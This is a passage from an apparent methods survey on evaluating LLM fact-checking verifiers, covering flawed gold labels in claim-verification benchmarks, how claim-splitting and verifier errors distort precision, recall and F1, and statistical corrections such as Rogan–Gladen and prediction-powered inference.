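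The two studies used different models, claims and labelling criteria, so the evidence may not be the whole explanation. *Factcheck-Bench* counted a claim as true if the annotators could establish it by any search, whereas Song and colleagues counted a claim as unsupported if ten search results failed to establish it, even if it was true. The search results contradicted only 9 of the 144 unsupported claims. Song and colleagues looked further into 15 of the inconclusive claims, confirming one and finding weak evidence against another. Some of GPT-4o's wrong acceptances are therefore probably true claims that it accepted on little evidence, and whether that is a serious error depends on what the score is used for.

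### How JSFactCheckBench fixes the evidence and the date

In *Rethinking the Evaluation of LLM Fact-Checkers*, Niwa, Yamada and colleagues (2026) try to remove this uncertainty by recording the basis for each label. Their dataset, JSFactCheckBench, which appeared in October 2026, contains 1,913 Japanese claims from 170 answers that eleven models gave to 85 questions about misleading information that had circulated on Japanese social media. One question was whether calling an ambulance in Japan is free.

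Three professional annotators judged every claim against up to ten web pages. The pages came from 1,397 domains that the researchers had listed in advance, mostly belonging to public bodies, universities, companies and news organizations. The researchers left out two fact-checking sites, whose articles could give away the verdict. Each label applies as of the date the evidence was collected, because the answers to 46% of the questions can change. Each claim took about nine minutes of annotators' time and cost about $7.50.

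The annotators' labels came out as follows:

| Label | Claims | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Supported | 929 | 48.6% |
| Refuted | 250 | 13.1% |
| NotEnoughInfo | 559 | 29.2% |
| Unevaluable (opinions, for example) | 175 | 9.1% |

When the annotators disagreed, a single vote for Supported or Refuted overrode two votes for NotEnoughInfo, and a majority vote decided only between Supported and Refuted. This rule is sensible if the other two annotators missed a decisive passage. But if the one annotator read too much into the passage, the label is wrong, and a verifier that correctly answers NotEnoughInfo loses a point.

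Under the guidelines, annotators label a claim that something did not happen as Supported if none of the pages mentions it happening. For example, the claim that the Japan Meteorological Agency has not announced that extreme heat will begin in April 2024 is Supported if no page mentions such an announcement. For most other claims, finding nothing means NotEnoughInfo. The instructions for the models omit this exception, which could be the only reason a model's label differs from the gold label. Critiques contain many negative claims, such as "the report gives no margin of error".

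To validate the labels, two more annotators independently relabelled 50 of the claims. Their labels and the original ones all matched on 47 claims (94%, 95% interval 84% to 98%). That is high for a three-way choice, but the new annotators received the passage behind the original judgment, so the result shows only that people read the same passage the same way. The first annotators may still have overlooked a better page, which was a large part of the difficulty in *Factcheck-Bench*.

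The labels also depend on how the answers were split. Niwa and colleagues used Llama 3 8B, a small model from 2024, to split them into claims. Nobody checked whether it dropped content, so the 1,913 labels can't be used to detect omissions or hallucinated subclaims. Although the annotators could see the full answer, they judged whether each claim was true and had no label for a claim that the answer never made. Twenty claims that all three annotators found unintelligible were discarded.

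### Claims that answer the question directly

The annotators also marked whether each claim directly answers the question or only adds related information. "Calling an ambulance is generally free of charge" is a direct answer, while "medical treatment at the receiving hospital may incur a fee" is supplementary. Niwa and colleagues then tested six verifiers: four open Japanese models with 8 to 12 billion parameters, and two commercial models, GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 5. They left out the unevaluable claims, which leaves 1,738. When the models read each claim with a long extract from the page that the annotators had cited, their accuracy was:

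| Verifier | All claims | Direct answers | Supplementary claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-Swallow | 0.648 | 0.563 | 0.687 |
| Qwen3-Swallow | 0.741 | 0.697 | 0.754 |
| LLM-jp-4 | 0.741 | 0.710 | 0.746 |
| Mistral-Nemo-Japanese | 0.699 | 0.648 | 0.725 |
| GPT-5.1 | 0.741 | 0.707 | 0.747 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.746 | 0.670 | 0.770 |

Every model did worse on direct answers than on supplementary claims, by 4 to 12 percentage points. The difference is statistically significant for Llama-3.1-Swallow, Mistral-Nemo-Japanese and Claude Sonnet 5. A different mix of labels doesn't explain it, since 54% of the direct answers and 55% of the supplementary claims are Supported. Llama-3.1-Swallow got 56% of the direct answers right, 2 percentage points more than a verifier that called every claim Supported would get.

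Claude Sonnet 5 has the highest overall accuracy, but on direct answers it has the lowest accuracy of the four best models, significantly below GPT-5.1. Supplementary claims outnumber direct answers by about 2.5 to 1, so the overall figure mostly reflects claims that matter less to the person asking. Niwa and colleagues don't establish why direct answers are harder. They may be harder because the questions come from rumours, so a direct answer has to take a position on the disputed point, while supplementary claims are often background that many pages confirm.

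### Longer sources and added context

These accuracy figures give the amount of error but not its direction. The experiments with different inputs reveal more. Niwa and colleagues gave the models either the short passage that the annotators had quoted, an extract of up to 6,000 characters around it, or short extracts from up to ten pages, one of which contained the passage. They also tried adding the original question and the whole answer from which the claim came. Scores here are macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for the three labels, with the reference date stated each time:

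| Verifier | Quoted passage | Long extract | Up to ten pages | Quoted passage, with question and answer added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-Swallow | 0.684 | 0.582 | 0.521 | 0.350 |
| Qwen3-Swallow | 0.666 | 0.654 | 0.622 | 0.352 |
| LLM-jp-4 | 0.741 | 0.675 | 0.618 | 0.370 |
| Mistral-Nemo-Japanese | 0.745 | 0.664 | 0.584 | 0.334 |
| GPT-5.1 | 0.776 | 0.716 | 0.705 | 0.714 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.761 | 0.726 | 0.707 | 0.750 |

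All six models lost accuracy when they had to find the relevant lines in a longer text. The open models mostly lost more when they also had to choose among pages, while the two commercial models barely did. A test that supplies the deciding passage therefore understates the gap between weaker and stronger verifiers in use. The scores for the quoted passage may also be somewhat too high. Annotators were instructed not to record an evidence link for NotEnoughInfo claims, and it isn't clear what the models read in place of a passage for those. A blank would have revealed the label.

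Adding the question and answer harmed the open models' verdicts far more, clearly pushing them towards Supported. The share of claims that LLM-jp-4 labelled Supported rose from 54% to 93%. Only 929 of the 1,738 claims are Supported, so it must have given that label to at least 85% of the others. The open models seem to have treated the answer as evidence, even though the prompt warned that the answer might be wrong and that agreement with it was no evidence for the claim.

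Showing a small verifier the original text, instead of decontextualizing each claim, can remove most of its ability to reject claims. Claude Sonnet 5 lost only about one point, and GPT-5.1 lost six.

Stating the reference date had a much smaller effect. It changed scores by at most 0.063 in either direction, and the change was significant for only three of the models.

### Too lenient on some claims and too strict on others

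A single verifier can err in different directions on different material. In *What Do Claim Verification Datasets Actually Test?*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) trained a one-billion-parameter verifier to write out its reasoning before each verdict, then sorted its errors by type. On a collection of general test sets, its most common error, found in 5.3% of all examples, was to accept a claim because it shared words with the document. In another 4.6%, it failed to combine information from several sentences.

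On scientific claims, the most common error was excessive caution (41% of errors). The verifier tended to reject a claim unless the document explicitly stated every part of it. For example, it rejected a true claim about what the 1,000 Genomes Project makes possible because the document didn't mention the number of genomes. Another 33% of errors involved negation or time. On mathematical claims, the most common error was faulty arithmetic (43%).

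These proportions describe a very small model, and Rao and Callison-Burch note that a larger one might err differently. The verifier's written reasoning also does not always show why it reached a verdict. In one of their examples, it correctly accepts the claim that water boils at 100°C from a document that gives 212°F, but its reasoning equates 100°C with 100°F.

The verifier learned from reasoning that GPT-4o-mini produced for 30,400 examples. Rao and Callison-Burch discarded the 21% of examples on which GPT-4o-mini's verdict differed from the human label, without checking which was right. This treats every disagreement as the model's mistake, although some of the human labels could be wrong.

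### Wrong and ambiguous labels in standard test sets

Seo, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying the Verifiers*, investigated disagreements between model verdicts and human labels. They sampled 1,749 examples from 14 datasets, including most of those that Rao and Callison-Burch used. Each example pairs a document with a statement, and about half of the statements were labelled "attributable", meaning that the document supports them. Four models judged every example, and at least one disagreed with the human label in 40% of cases. Another model then assessed the reasoning behind the disagreeing verdicts and found it complete, coherent and sound in 344 cases.

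Five of the authors rechecked these 344 cases, with two people on each. The human label was wrong in 117 cases (6.7% of all the examples), and the model was wrong in 68. The other 159 (9.1% of all the examples) were ambiguous, because the reviewers could not agree or saw a debatable point. The model was therefore right in 63% of the disputes that had a clear answer.

Seo and colleagues warn against treating the combined 16% as an error rate for the original datasets, because they had filtered and rebalanced the data. They first used a model to filter out unverifiable statements, which removed about 42% of the candidates, and then balanced the labels.

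The models' output also determined which labels people rechecked. Nobody rechecked a wrong label if all four models agreed with it, or any of the roughly 350 disputed cases in which the model's reasoning had failed a test. The reviewers also read the model's reasoning before they decided, and a fluent argument may have persuaded them in borderline cases. The task was hard, as the two reviewers agreed only 52% of the time before a second round of checks. The 117 wrong labels are good evidence that standard test sets contain many errors, but they are not a random sample of those errors.

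Before the review, 876 examples were labelled "attributable" and 873 "not attributable". Afterwards, with the ambiguous cases removed, the numbers were 897 and 693. For the "attributable" group to grow this much, at least 69 of the 117 corrections must have changed "not attributable" to "attributable". The original annotators had therefore been too strict more often than too lenient, at least in the reviewed cases. Part of this imbalance may come from the models used for screening, because a lenient model mostly disagrees with "not attributable" labels, so those are the labels that people get to correct.

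### What the corrections did to the ranking of verifiers

Seo and colleagues call the cleaned set ClearFacts and the set of ambiguous cases GrayFacts. They ranked nine verifiers before and after the cleaning, leaving out the four models that had screened the labels. Five of the nine, with macro-F1 on a scale of 0 to 100, were:

| Verifier | Original labels | Rank | ClearFacts | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
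| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 76.0 | 1 | 86.0 | 1 |
| MiniCheck 7B | 73.4 | 2 | 81.2 | 5 |
| o1 | 72.7 | 3 | 85.4 | 2 |
| R1-distilled Qwen 32B | 70.8 | 4 | 82.9 | 3 |
| R1-distilled Llama 70B | 69.7 | 5 | 81.7 | 4 |

The other four kept their places. MiniCheck is a small model trained to check claims against documents. On the original labels it beat o1, a much larger reasoning model from OpenAI, by less than a point, but on the cleaned set it trails o1 by four points. Anyone choosing a verifier from the original ranking would have wrongly concluded that the cheaper model was as good as o1 on these examples.

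Performance on GrayFacts, the set of ambiguous cases, helps explain the change. Measured against the original labels, MiniCheck scored 30.9 and o1 scored 9.4. Part of MiniCheck's high ranking had come from matching the original annotators on questions that the reviewers considered open. o1's score was very low partly because a case could only enter GrayFacts if a model had disagreed with the human label, and o1 often reaches the same verdicts as other large models.

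The same selection effect casts some doubt on the new ranking. The models that screened the labels included o3-mini, a close relative of o1, and a Llama model. Corrections that started from these models' disagreements would tend to favor related models. If people who had not seen any model's reasoning rechecked a random sample of labels, the results would show how much of the four-point gap remains.

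GrayFacts is also useful for studying leniency because its statements have no clearly right verdict. In the three largest categories of ambiguity, o1 accepted 81% to 87% of the statements when given plain instructions, but only 53% to 60% when the prompt included nine worked examples. The same examples raised its score on ClearFacts from 85.4 to 88.7. A verifier's leniency on borderline claims therefore depends heavily on the prompt, and a validation done with one prompt may not hold for another.

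### How noisy gold labels distort the measured error

Wrong gold labels can make a verifier look better than it is if it makes the same mistakes as the human labellers, or worse if it doesn't.

Suppose first that their mistakes are unrelated. A verifier that is always right judges 1,000 claims, of which 900 are correct and 100 incorrect. The annotators mislabel 5% of each group:

| | Gold label: correct | Gold label: incorrect |
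|---|---|---|
| Verifier accepts | 855 | 45 |
| Verifier rejects | 5 | 95 |

Overall agreement is 95%, as one would expect. Sensitivity is 855/860, or 0.99. But specificity is only 95/140, or 0.68, so a perfect verifier appears to miss a third of the errors. The annotators produced all of these "missed errors" themselves by mislabelling 45 correct claims. In general, if a share $q$ of the claims is incorrect and annotators mislabel a share $\eta$ of each group, the measured specificity of a perfect verifier is

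$$\frac{q(1-\eta)}{q(1-\eta) + (1-q)\eta}$$

This is 0.95 when half of the claims are incorrect, as in a balanced test set, but falls to 0.50 when 5% are incorrect. The rarer the errors in the texts, the more a low specificity may reflect annotators' mistakes rather than the verifier accepting incorrect claims. Usually there are few claims that annotators marked incorrect but the verifier accepted, and rechecking them would reveal much of the problem. It would still miss incorrect claims that both accepted.

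Now suppose the people and the verifier overlook the same errors. Both accept 30 of the 100 incorrect claims and judge everything else correctly. Only 70 claims then have the gold label "incorrect", and the verifier rejects all of them. Its measured specificity is 1.0, although it misses 30% of the errors.

People and the verifier could plausibly make the same mistakes of this kind. Of the 68 cases in which Seo and colleagues found the model at fault, it had missed a detail of the statement in 47% and misread the evidence in 37%. People also miss details when they are tired or working through a long document. One of Song and colleagues' annotators accepted a claim about the writer Luis Guillermo Rivera because of a search result about another writer, Guillermo Sucre. A verifier that matches on shared words could easily make the same mistake. If people see the verifier's verdict or reasoning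 before they decide, they are even more likely to repeat its mistakes.

### Why people disagree about single claims

How much additional annotators help depends on why the labels are wrong. Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026), in *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, borrow a model from survey research and psychological testing to separate the causes. On an underlying scale, the label that annotator $i$ gives to item $j$ on occasion $t$ is

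$$Y_{ijt} = \mu_j + \beta_j + \rho_i + \sigma_{ijt}$$

Here $\mu_j$ is the true answer, $\beta_j$ is error from the item's difficulty, $\rho_i$ is the annotator's lasting tendency, such as strictness, and $\sigma_{ijt}$ is a momentary lapse. For questions without a single right answer, a separate truth for each annotator replaces $\mu_j$.

The three annotators of Song and colleagues agreed on 41 of the 50 claims that they all labelled (Fleiss' kappa was 0.73). The other nine claims show several kinds of disagreement. One annotator confused two writers, which was a lapse. Another refused to accept that parents "can" choose traits such as eye colour because the search results said only that they "could", which looks like a personal standard of strictness. Other claims were difficult for everyone. The annotators gave three different labels to the claim that a karate title in 1968 "solidified"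 Chuck Norris's reputation as one of the best martial artists in the world. A search can confirm the title and the reputation without showing that one led to the other.

GrayFacts points to difficult items as a common cause. In 38% of its cases the document is incomplete or only hints at the answer, and in 30% the wording is ambiguous. Another 20% depend on outside knowledge, such as that "Red Devils" and "United" are both names for Manchester United. About 10% involve rounding, such as whether a document that gives 1,000.3 supports a statement of 1,000.

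Chew and colleagues tested their model on a dataset in which four annotators judged whether one sentence follows from another, a task close to verification. The annotators explained their labels and, about two months later, reviewed each other's explanations and their own. With the consensus label taken as the truth, the odds of an error were nine times as high on ambiguous items as on the rest, and Chew and colleagues estimated error rates of about 35% and 6%. Some of that difference results from their method, because they used the same annotations to identify the ambiguous items.

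The researchers then counted a label as an error only if the same annotator later rejected it. By this standard, almost all the variation in errors was between annotators rather than items, and ambiguous items had slightly fewer errors. Annotators mostly stood by their readings of ambiguous sentences, even when others read them differently. With only four annotators and one dataset, the sizes of these effects are uncertain. But if the pattern holds for claims, a majority vote on an ambiguous claim can record which reading more annotators chose, and a verifier that uses the other reading is counted as wrong.

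Collecting more labels per claim reduces the effect of annotators' lapses, and using a larger and more varied group of annotators reduces the effect of their personal tendencies. Neither helps when nearly all annotators make the same mistake on an item.

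## How splitting and checking errors combine in precision and recall

A precision score combines many verdicts, so wrong acceptances and wrong rejections partly offset each other. The size of this effect depends on the verifier's sensitivity and specificity, and on the share of claims that are correct.

### How a verifier changes precision

Let $p$ be the true precision of a list of claims, and write $se$ and $sp$ for the verifier's sensitivity and specificity. The verifier accepts a share $se$ of the correct claims and a share $1 - sp$ of the incorrect ones, so on average it reports a precision of

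$$q = p \cdot se + (1-p)(1-sp)$$

A verifier with a sensitivity of 0.95 and a specificity of 0.70 would report a precision of 0.82 for a text whose true precision is 0.80. Of that 0.82, 0.76 comes from correct claims and 0.06 from incorrect claims that it should have rejected. For a text whose true precision is 0.60, it would report 0.69. Both scores are too high, and the gap between the two texts shrinks from 20 points to 13.

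The amount of shrinkage follows from subtracting one reported score from the other:

$$q_1 - q_2 = (se + sp - 1)(p_1 - p_2)$$

The factor $se + sp - 1$, called Youden's J, is 1 for a perfect verifier and 0 for one whose verdicts are unrelated to correctness. Here it is 0.65. Collot and colleagues give this shrinkage as their main reason for choosing judges by balanced accuracy, which ranks them in the same order as J. The shrinkage also means that detecting the difference between systems with precisions of 0.80 and 0.60 takes about twice as many claims with this verifier as with a perfect one.

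Texts with similar true precision can get very different scores from different verifiers. GPT-4o had a sensitivity of 0.96 and a specificity of 0.60 on the claims of Song and colleagues, while GPT-4 had 0.71 and 0.80 in *Factcheck-Bench*. If both kept those rates on texts with a true precision of 0.80, the measured precision would be 0.85 with GPT-4o and 0.61 with GPT-4.

### Where the errors cancel

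Setting $q$ equal to $p$ gives the one precision at which the reported score is right:

$$p^* = \frac{1 - sp}{(1 - sp) + (1 - se)} = \frac{0.30}{0.35} \approx 0.857$$

The verifier overstates precision below this point and understates it above. The example verifier would report a precision of 0.95 for a flawless text and 0.30 for a text with no correct claims. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025) derive the same threshold for model judges in general in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*.

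Suppose that 857 of 1,000 claims are correct, for a true precision of 0.857. The verifier rejects 43 correct claims and accepts 43 incorrect ones. These errors cancel, so the reported precision is also 0.857, but 86 verdicts are wrong, and 30% of the claims that the verifier marks as errors are correct. Someone who only compared the verifier's average with a human average would miss these errors and would not see that the verifier overstates the precision of worse texts.

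### FActScore's validation

The validation of FActScore in 2023 is an early case of a good average with much weaker verdicts behind it. Min and colleagues compared automatic scores with human ones for biographies by three systems: InstructGPT, ChatGPT and PerplexityAI, which combines a language model with web search. They also measured how well each verifier found the unsupported facts, this time using facts that people had split. The results for the two best verifiers were:

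| Biographies by | Human score | LLaMA verifier: score | LLaMA verifier: F1 on unsupported facts | ChatGPT verifier: score | ChatGPT verifier: F1 on unsupported facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT | 42.5 | 41.1 | 83.2 | 47.6 | 87.5 |
| ChatGPT | 58.3 | 58.7 | 70.5 | 65.1 | 80.2 |
| PerplexityAI | 71.5 | 61.6 | 53.3 | 72.3 | 65.8 |

The LLaMA verifier accepted a fact only if a second model, which estimated how likely the fact's wording was given Wikipedia, accepted it too.

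The ChatGPT verifier was better at finding unsupported facts in all three sets, but the LLaMA verifier came closer to the human average in two of them. Min and colleagues explain that the ChatGPT verifier mostly erred by accepting unsupported facts, whereas the LLaMA verifier erred about equally in both directions.

The table is enough to estimate how many verdicts were wrong. In ChatGPT's biographies, people rejected 41.7% of the facts and the LLaMA verifier rejected 41.3%. An F1 of 70.5 means that they agreed in rejecting only about 29% of all the facts, so the verifier wrongly accepted about 12% and wrongly rejected another 12%. Roughly a quarter of its verdicts were wrong, but the two kinds of error nearly cancelled out, so its average was off by only 0.4 points. By the same calculation, the ChatGPT verifier got about 15% of the verdicts wrong, but its average was off by 6.8 points because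 nearly three quarters of its errors were wrong acceptances. These figures are approximate because the average gives each biography equal weight, while F1 pools all the facts.

Neither verifier came within two points of the human score for all three systems. The LLaMA verifier was 9.9 points too low on PerplexityAI, while tossing a coin for every fact would give a score of 50, which is 7.5 points from the human score for InstructGPT. Keeping the error below two points each time requires picking the better verifier for each system, which is possible only if one already knows the human score. Min and colleagues recommend running both verifiers on any new system. When they tried the method on ten ChatGPT summaries of research papers, the automatic score was 7.4 points too high.

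### Adding the decomposer's errors

Suppose a critique makes ten points, six sound and four unsound, so its true precision is 0.60. The decomposer drops two of the unsound points and adds one false claim that isn't in the critique. The resulting list has nine claims, six of them sound, so its precision is 0.67. The verifier from before accepts on average 5.7 of the six sound claims and 0.9 of the three unsound ones, so the measured precision is 6.6/9, or 0.73.

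With a perfect split, the same verifier would have reported 0.69. The invented claim brings the reported score closer to the true one, since the score would be 0.79 without it. Stopping the decomposer from inventing claims, but not from dropping them, would therefore make this score less accurate.

If a decomposer invents nothing and keeps a share $k_s$ of the sound claims and a share $k_u$ of the unsound ones, the precision $p'$ of its list satisfies

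$$\frac{p'}{1-p'} = \frac{k_s}{k_u} \cdot \frac{p}{1-p}$$

The decomposer affects precision only through the ratio $k_s/k_u$. If it loses half of the sound points and half of the unsound ones, precision stays the same on average. If it keeps all the sound points and half of the unsound ones, the odds that a point is sound double, which raises this critique's precision from 0.60 to 0.75.

The arithmetic so far treats the verifier's error rates as fixed, but the split can change them. When Magomere and colleagues examined their system's wrong verdicts, they repeatedly found that the decomposer had left a statement with several parts whole and the verifier had accepted it on evidence for only some of them. Splitting too little can therefore lower specificity. *The Alignment Bottleneck in Decomposition-Based Claim Verification* (2026) found that splitting improves verdicts when each subclaim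 has its own evidence and a reliable verdict, but can otherwise make no difference or make them worse. Experiments that swap one stage at a time, covered later, measure these effects directly.

A good verifier can make up for some extraction errors. *The Warrant Gap* (2026) studies a fact-checking system in which one component selects pieces of evidence and another reaches the verdict. The second could reject pieces that the first had combined wrongly, but it could not supply pieces the first had not selected.

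### Recall and F1

A matcher's errors change recall in the same way. Suppose a complete reference list has ten points and the critique covers five, so true recall is 0.50. The matcher correctly matches 90% of covered points and wrongly matches 10% of uncovered ones. On average, it reports 4.5 + 0.5 = 5 matches out of ten, which gives the correct recall. The errors cancel because the two error rates are equal and half the points are covered.

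Suppose the reference list wrongly omits three of the points that the critique also misses. The list then has seven points, and the matcher reports 4.5 + 0.2 = 4.7 matches, or 0.67. The short list causes all of the overstatement, and the matcher's errors slightly reduce it, since a perfect matcher would report 5/7, or 0.71.

Together, the errors in precision and recall raise F1 from 0.55 to 0.70:

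| | True value | After list errors | Reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Precision | 0.60 | 0.67 | 0.73 |
| Recall | 0.50 | 0.71 | 0.67 |
| F1 | 0.55 | 0.69 | 0.70 |

Most of the increase comes from six errors in the lists: two dropped claims, one invented claim and three missing reference points.

A dropped claim can also lower recall if the matcher reads the extracted claims instead of the original text. *Beyond Precision* (2026) uses a model to extract the claims and defines recall as the share of reference facts that those claims cover. If the decomposer drops a sound claim that was the only one covering a reference fact, both precision and recall fall.

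### Random loss and systematic loss

Suppose the decomposer drops two of the critique's ten points at random. The remaining eight have a 33% chance of a precision of 0.50, a 53% chance of 0.63, and a 13% chance of 0.75. The average is still 0.60. The typical error is about 0.08 for a single critique, but under 0.01 for the average of 100 critiques.

If the decomposer drops two unsound points every time, the list's precision is always 0.75, and averaging over 100 critiques doesn't correct the error. Averaging doesn't correct systematic omissions from reference lists either. Leaving out points at random makes recall noisier, but leaving out points that the critique misses makes recall too high.

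Some loss probably depends on whether the dropped claims are correct. Claimify is designed to discard sentences that it can't interpret with confidence, and vague criticisms may be wrong more often than specific ones. If similar models write the critique and the reference list, they may overlook the same faults. A drop rate alone doesn't show whether the loss is harmful, so when inspectors find a dropped claim, they should also record whether it was correct, which few studies do.

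### Scoring by the weakest claim

Some systems accept a text only if every one of its claims passes. *Reasoning-CV* (2025) gives the example of FOLK, a claim-checking method that calls a statement true only if all its subclaims are true. Suppose that the verifier wrongly rejects each correct claim with probability $f$, and that its errors are independent. A sound text with $k$ claims then fails with probability

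$$1 - (1-f)^k$$

If $f$ is 10%, the false-alarm rate is 27% for texts with three claims and 65% for texts with ten. Even the example verifier, which wrongly rejects only 5% of correct claims, would fail 64% of sound texts with twenty claims. Scoring a review comment by its weakest premise, an approach covered later, carries the same risk.

Assuming that the verifier's errors are independent is pessimistic here. If its mistakes on a text all come from the same missing source page, they tend to occur together, and the false-alarm rate for the whole text may not be much higher than $f$.

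Splitting errors matter more under this rule than in an average. If 1% of extracted claims are hallucinated, about 18% of twenty-claim texts contain at least one. A false hallucinated claim lowers such a text's average score by about 5 points, but under this rule it can make the whole text fail. Dropping the only false claim lets a flawed text pass. Splitting the same text more finely also raises $k$, and with it the false-alarm rate.

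### The Rogan–Gladen correction

If a team knows its verifier's sensitivity and specificity, it can solve the formula for observed precision backwards:

$$\hat{p} = \frac{q + sp - 1}{se + sp - 1}$$

Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published this correction in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. Applying it to the scores from the start of this section gives the true values, (0.82 − 0.30)/0.65 = 0.80 and (0.69 − 0.30)/0.65 = 0.60.

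In practice a team has to estimate both rates from a sample of claims that people have labelled, and the sampling error carries over into the result. Lee and colleagues build a confidence interval on the variance

$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat p) \approx \frac{\dfrac{q(1-q)}{n} + (1-p)^2\,\dfrac{sp(1-sp)}{m_0} + p^2\,\dfrac{se(1-se)}{m_1}}{(se+sp-1)^2}$$

where $n$ is the number of claims with only a model verdict, and $m_0$ and $m_1$ are the numbers of labelled claims that are incorrect and correct. Suppose that the example verifier judges 2,000 claims with a true precision of 0.80 and that people label another 200, of which 40 are incorrect. The corrected estimate then has a 95% margin of about ±0.066.

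The team could also ignore the verifier and count the correct claims among the 200 labelled ones, which gives a smaller margin of ±0.055. The correction removes the bias from the verifier's 2,000 verdicts, but dividing by J adds more uncertainty than those verdicts remove.

Lee and colleagues work out when the correction is worth using. For a judge with equal sensitivity and specificity and a large labelled sample, both rates must be at least about 0.85, and a judge at that minimum beats human labels alone only if the true score is near 0.50. None of the seven models they tested on Chatbot Arena, where the judge picks the better of two answers, was good enough. GPT-4.1-mini was good enough on another benchmark, AlpacaEval, so whether the correction is worth using depends on the task as well as the judge.

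The correction can also produce a precision above 1, which is impossible, whenever the reported score is higher than the estimated sensitivity. *Conditional Accuracy Profiles* (2026) applied a version of the correction to judges that compare pairs of answers. Of 35 corrected accuracies, 30 were above 1.0, and 28 of those had 95% intervals entirely above 1.0. The paper keeps the raw accuracies as its main results and treats the corrected ones as a sign that the method has failed.

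Even when the correction works, it can only recover the score that the human annotators would have given. In the earlier example, a perfect verifier checked 1,000 claims, of which 900 were correct, and the annotators mislabelled 5% of both the correct and incorrect claims. The verifier's output gives the true precision of 0.90, but the correction changes it to 0.86, the share of claims that the annotators called correct.

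### Prediction-powered inference

A newer approach avoids estimating sensitivity and specificity. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, take the model's average over the large set and subtract its average error on the labelled sample:

$$\hat{p} = q - \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m} (\hat{y}_j - y_j)$$

Here $\hat{y}_j$ is 1 if the verifier accepts labelled claim $j$, and $y_j$ is 1 if people do. If the verifier accepts 82% of the labelled claims and people accept 80%, the team subtracts two points from the verifier's score on the large set. The resulting interval is valid however accurate the verifier is, as long as people label a random sample of the claims in question. *Revisiting inference after prediction* (2023) independently confirmed that the method's intervals are valid, unlike those of an earlier method that relied on much stronger assumptions.

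A refinement called PPI++ gives the verifier less weight when its verdicts are less informative. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, prove that in large samples prediction-powered inference has a smaller variance than the Rogan–Gladen correction. Their formulas give the following margins for the example with 200 human labels and 2,000 further verdicts:

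| Method | 95% margin |
|---|---|
| Human labels alone | ±0.055 |
| Rogan–Gladen | ±0.066 |
| Prediction-powered inference | ±0.047 |
| PPI++ | ±0.042 |

With PPI++, the 200 labels are about as informative as 340 would be without the verifier, a modest gain for 2,000 verdicts. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024) show in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* that this gain can't grow much when the judge is no better than the model it evaluates, because no way of removing the bias can then cut the number of human labels needed by more than half. They found even smaller gains in their experiments.

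Prediction-powered inference can give a wrong estimate when a team reuses labels on texts with a different precision. Suppose a team labels claims from texts with a precision of 0.60, where the example verifier overstates the score by nine points, and reuses those labels for texts with a precision of 0.80. The verifier's score for the second set is 0.82, so subtracting nine points gives 0.73, which is seven points too low. The older Rogan–Gladen correction still gives 0.80, because it needs only the verifier's sensitivity and specificity to stay the same. Lee and colleagues prefer it for this reason. Prediction-powered inference is better for a team that can label a fresh random sample for every evaluation.

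### Reporting scores with honest intervals

Many researchers skip these corrections when their judge agrees well with people. Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, simulated significance tests on the uncorrected scores. With yes-or-no verdicts and a Cohen's kappa of 0.81, which most researchers would consider excellent, the tests still found a nonexistent difference about 37% of the time instead of the intended 5%. For ratings on a scale, the problem was worst when agreement was between 0.80 and 0.90. A small bias in favour of one system barely affects kappa, but with enough items it will show up in a test as a real difference between systems.

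Arawjo recommends always correcting the scores, choosing items for human labelling at random, and collecting at least 30 labels per system. The team should tune the judge's prompt on separate data, because a judge tuned on the labelled items will look more accurate than it is. Arawjo also suggests a squared correlation of at least 0.4 between the judge's and people's verdicts, which for yes-or-no verdicts corresponds to a kappa of about 0.6. The example verifier reaches 0.46. Below 0.2, the judge adds so little that the team may as well use the human labels alone.

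The software Arawjo provides gives no corrected results below 15 labels, because the method can perform poorly with very few. Even 30 labels leave a wide interval, since the PPI++ margin in the example grows to about ±0.11 with 30 labels instead of 200. These margins also assume that claims are independent, but claims from the same text usually are not. A team can account for this by labelling every claim in a random sample of texts and resampling whole texts when computing the interval.

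An error rate estimated from a small sample can be very uncertain. *Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines* (2026) reports that experts rechecked 100 of the 14,274 claims a verifier had accepted and found five errors. The sample overrepresented claims that a second model disputed, which were wrong far more often than the others (27.3% against 2.2%). After adjusting for this, the paper estimates that 3.2% of all accepted claims were wrong, with an interval of 0.7% to 6.7%, or 95 to 963 claims. The errors found were fairly small, such as a heart-rate threshold of 175 beats per minute where the guideline gives 170. Because the experts rechecked only accepted claims, estimating how many correct claims the verifier had rejected would require a sample of the rejected claims.

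### When error rates differ between systems

Using one set of error rates to correct several systems reduces the labeling needed, but it can produce false differences. Suppose systems A and B both have a true precision of 0.70. The verifier has its usual specificity of 0.70 on A's claims but only 0.50 on B's, perhaps because B's mistakes sound more plausible. It reports 0.76 for A and 0.82 for B, a gap of six points. Correcting both scores with the rates measured on A gives 0.70 and 0.79, which widens the false gap to nine points because the correction divides it by J.

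*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) reports a much worse case with real data. Two models, Gemma 3 and Qwen 2.5, answered biology questions with known answers, and Gemma's true accuracy was 4.8 points higher. The judge, Mistral Large, had a J of 0.38 on Qwen's answers but only 0.09 on Gemma's, so it barely distinguished Gemma's right answers from its wrong ones. The raw verdicts put Gemma 12.7 points behind. The Rogan–Gladen correction with shared error rates put it 33 points behind, with an interval of 19 to 49. Prediction-powered inference with separate labels for each model correctly put Gemma ahead but overstated its lead at about 15 points.

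The FActScore results have a similar problem. By the earlier calculation, the LLaMA verifier's specificity is about 0.70 on ChatGPT's biographies and 0.84 on InstructGPT's. Its raw score for InstructGPT was 41.1, close to the human score of 42.5, but correcting that score with the error rates from ChatGPT's biographies would have lowered it to about 23.

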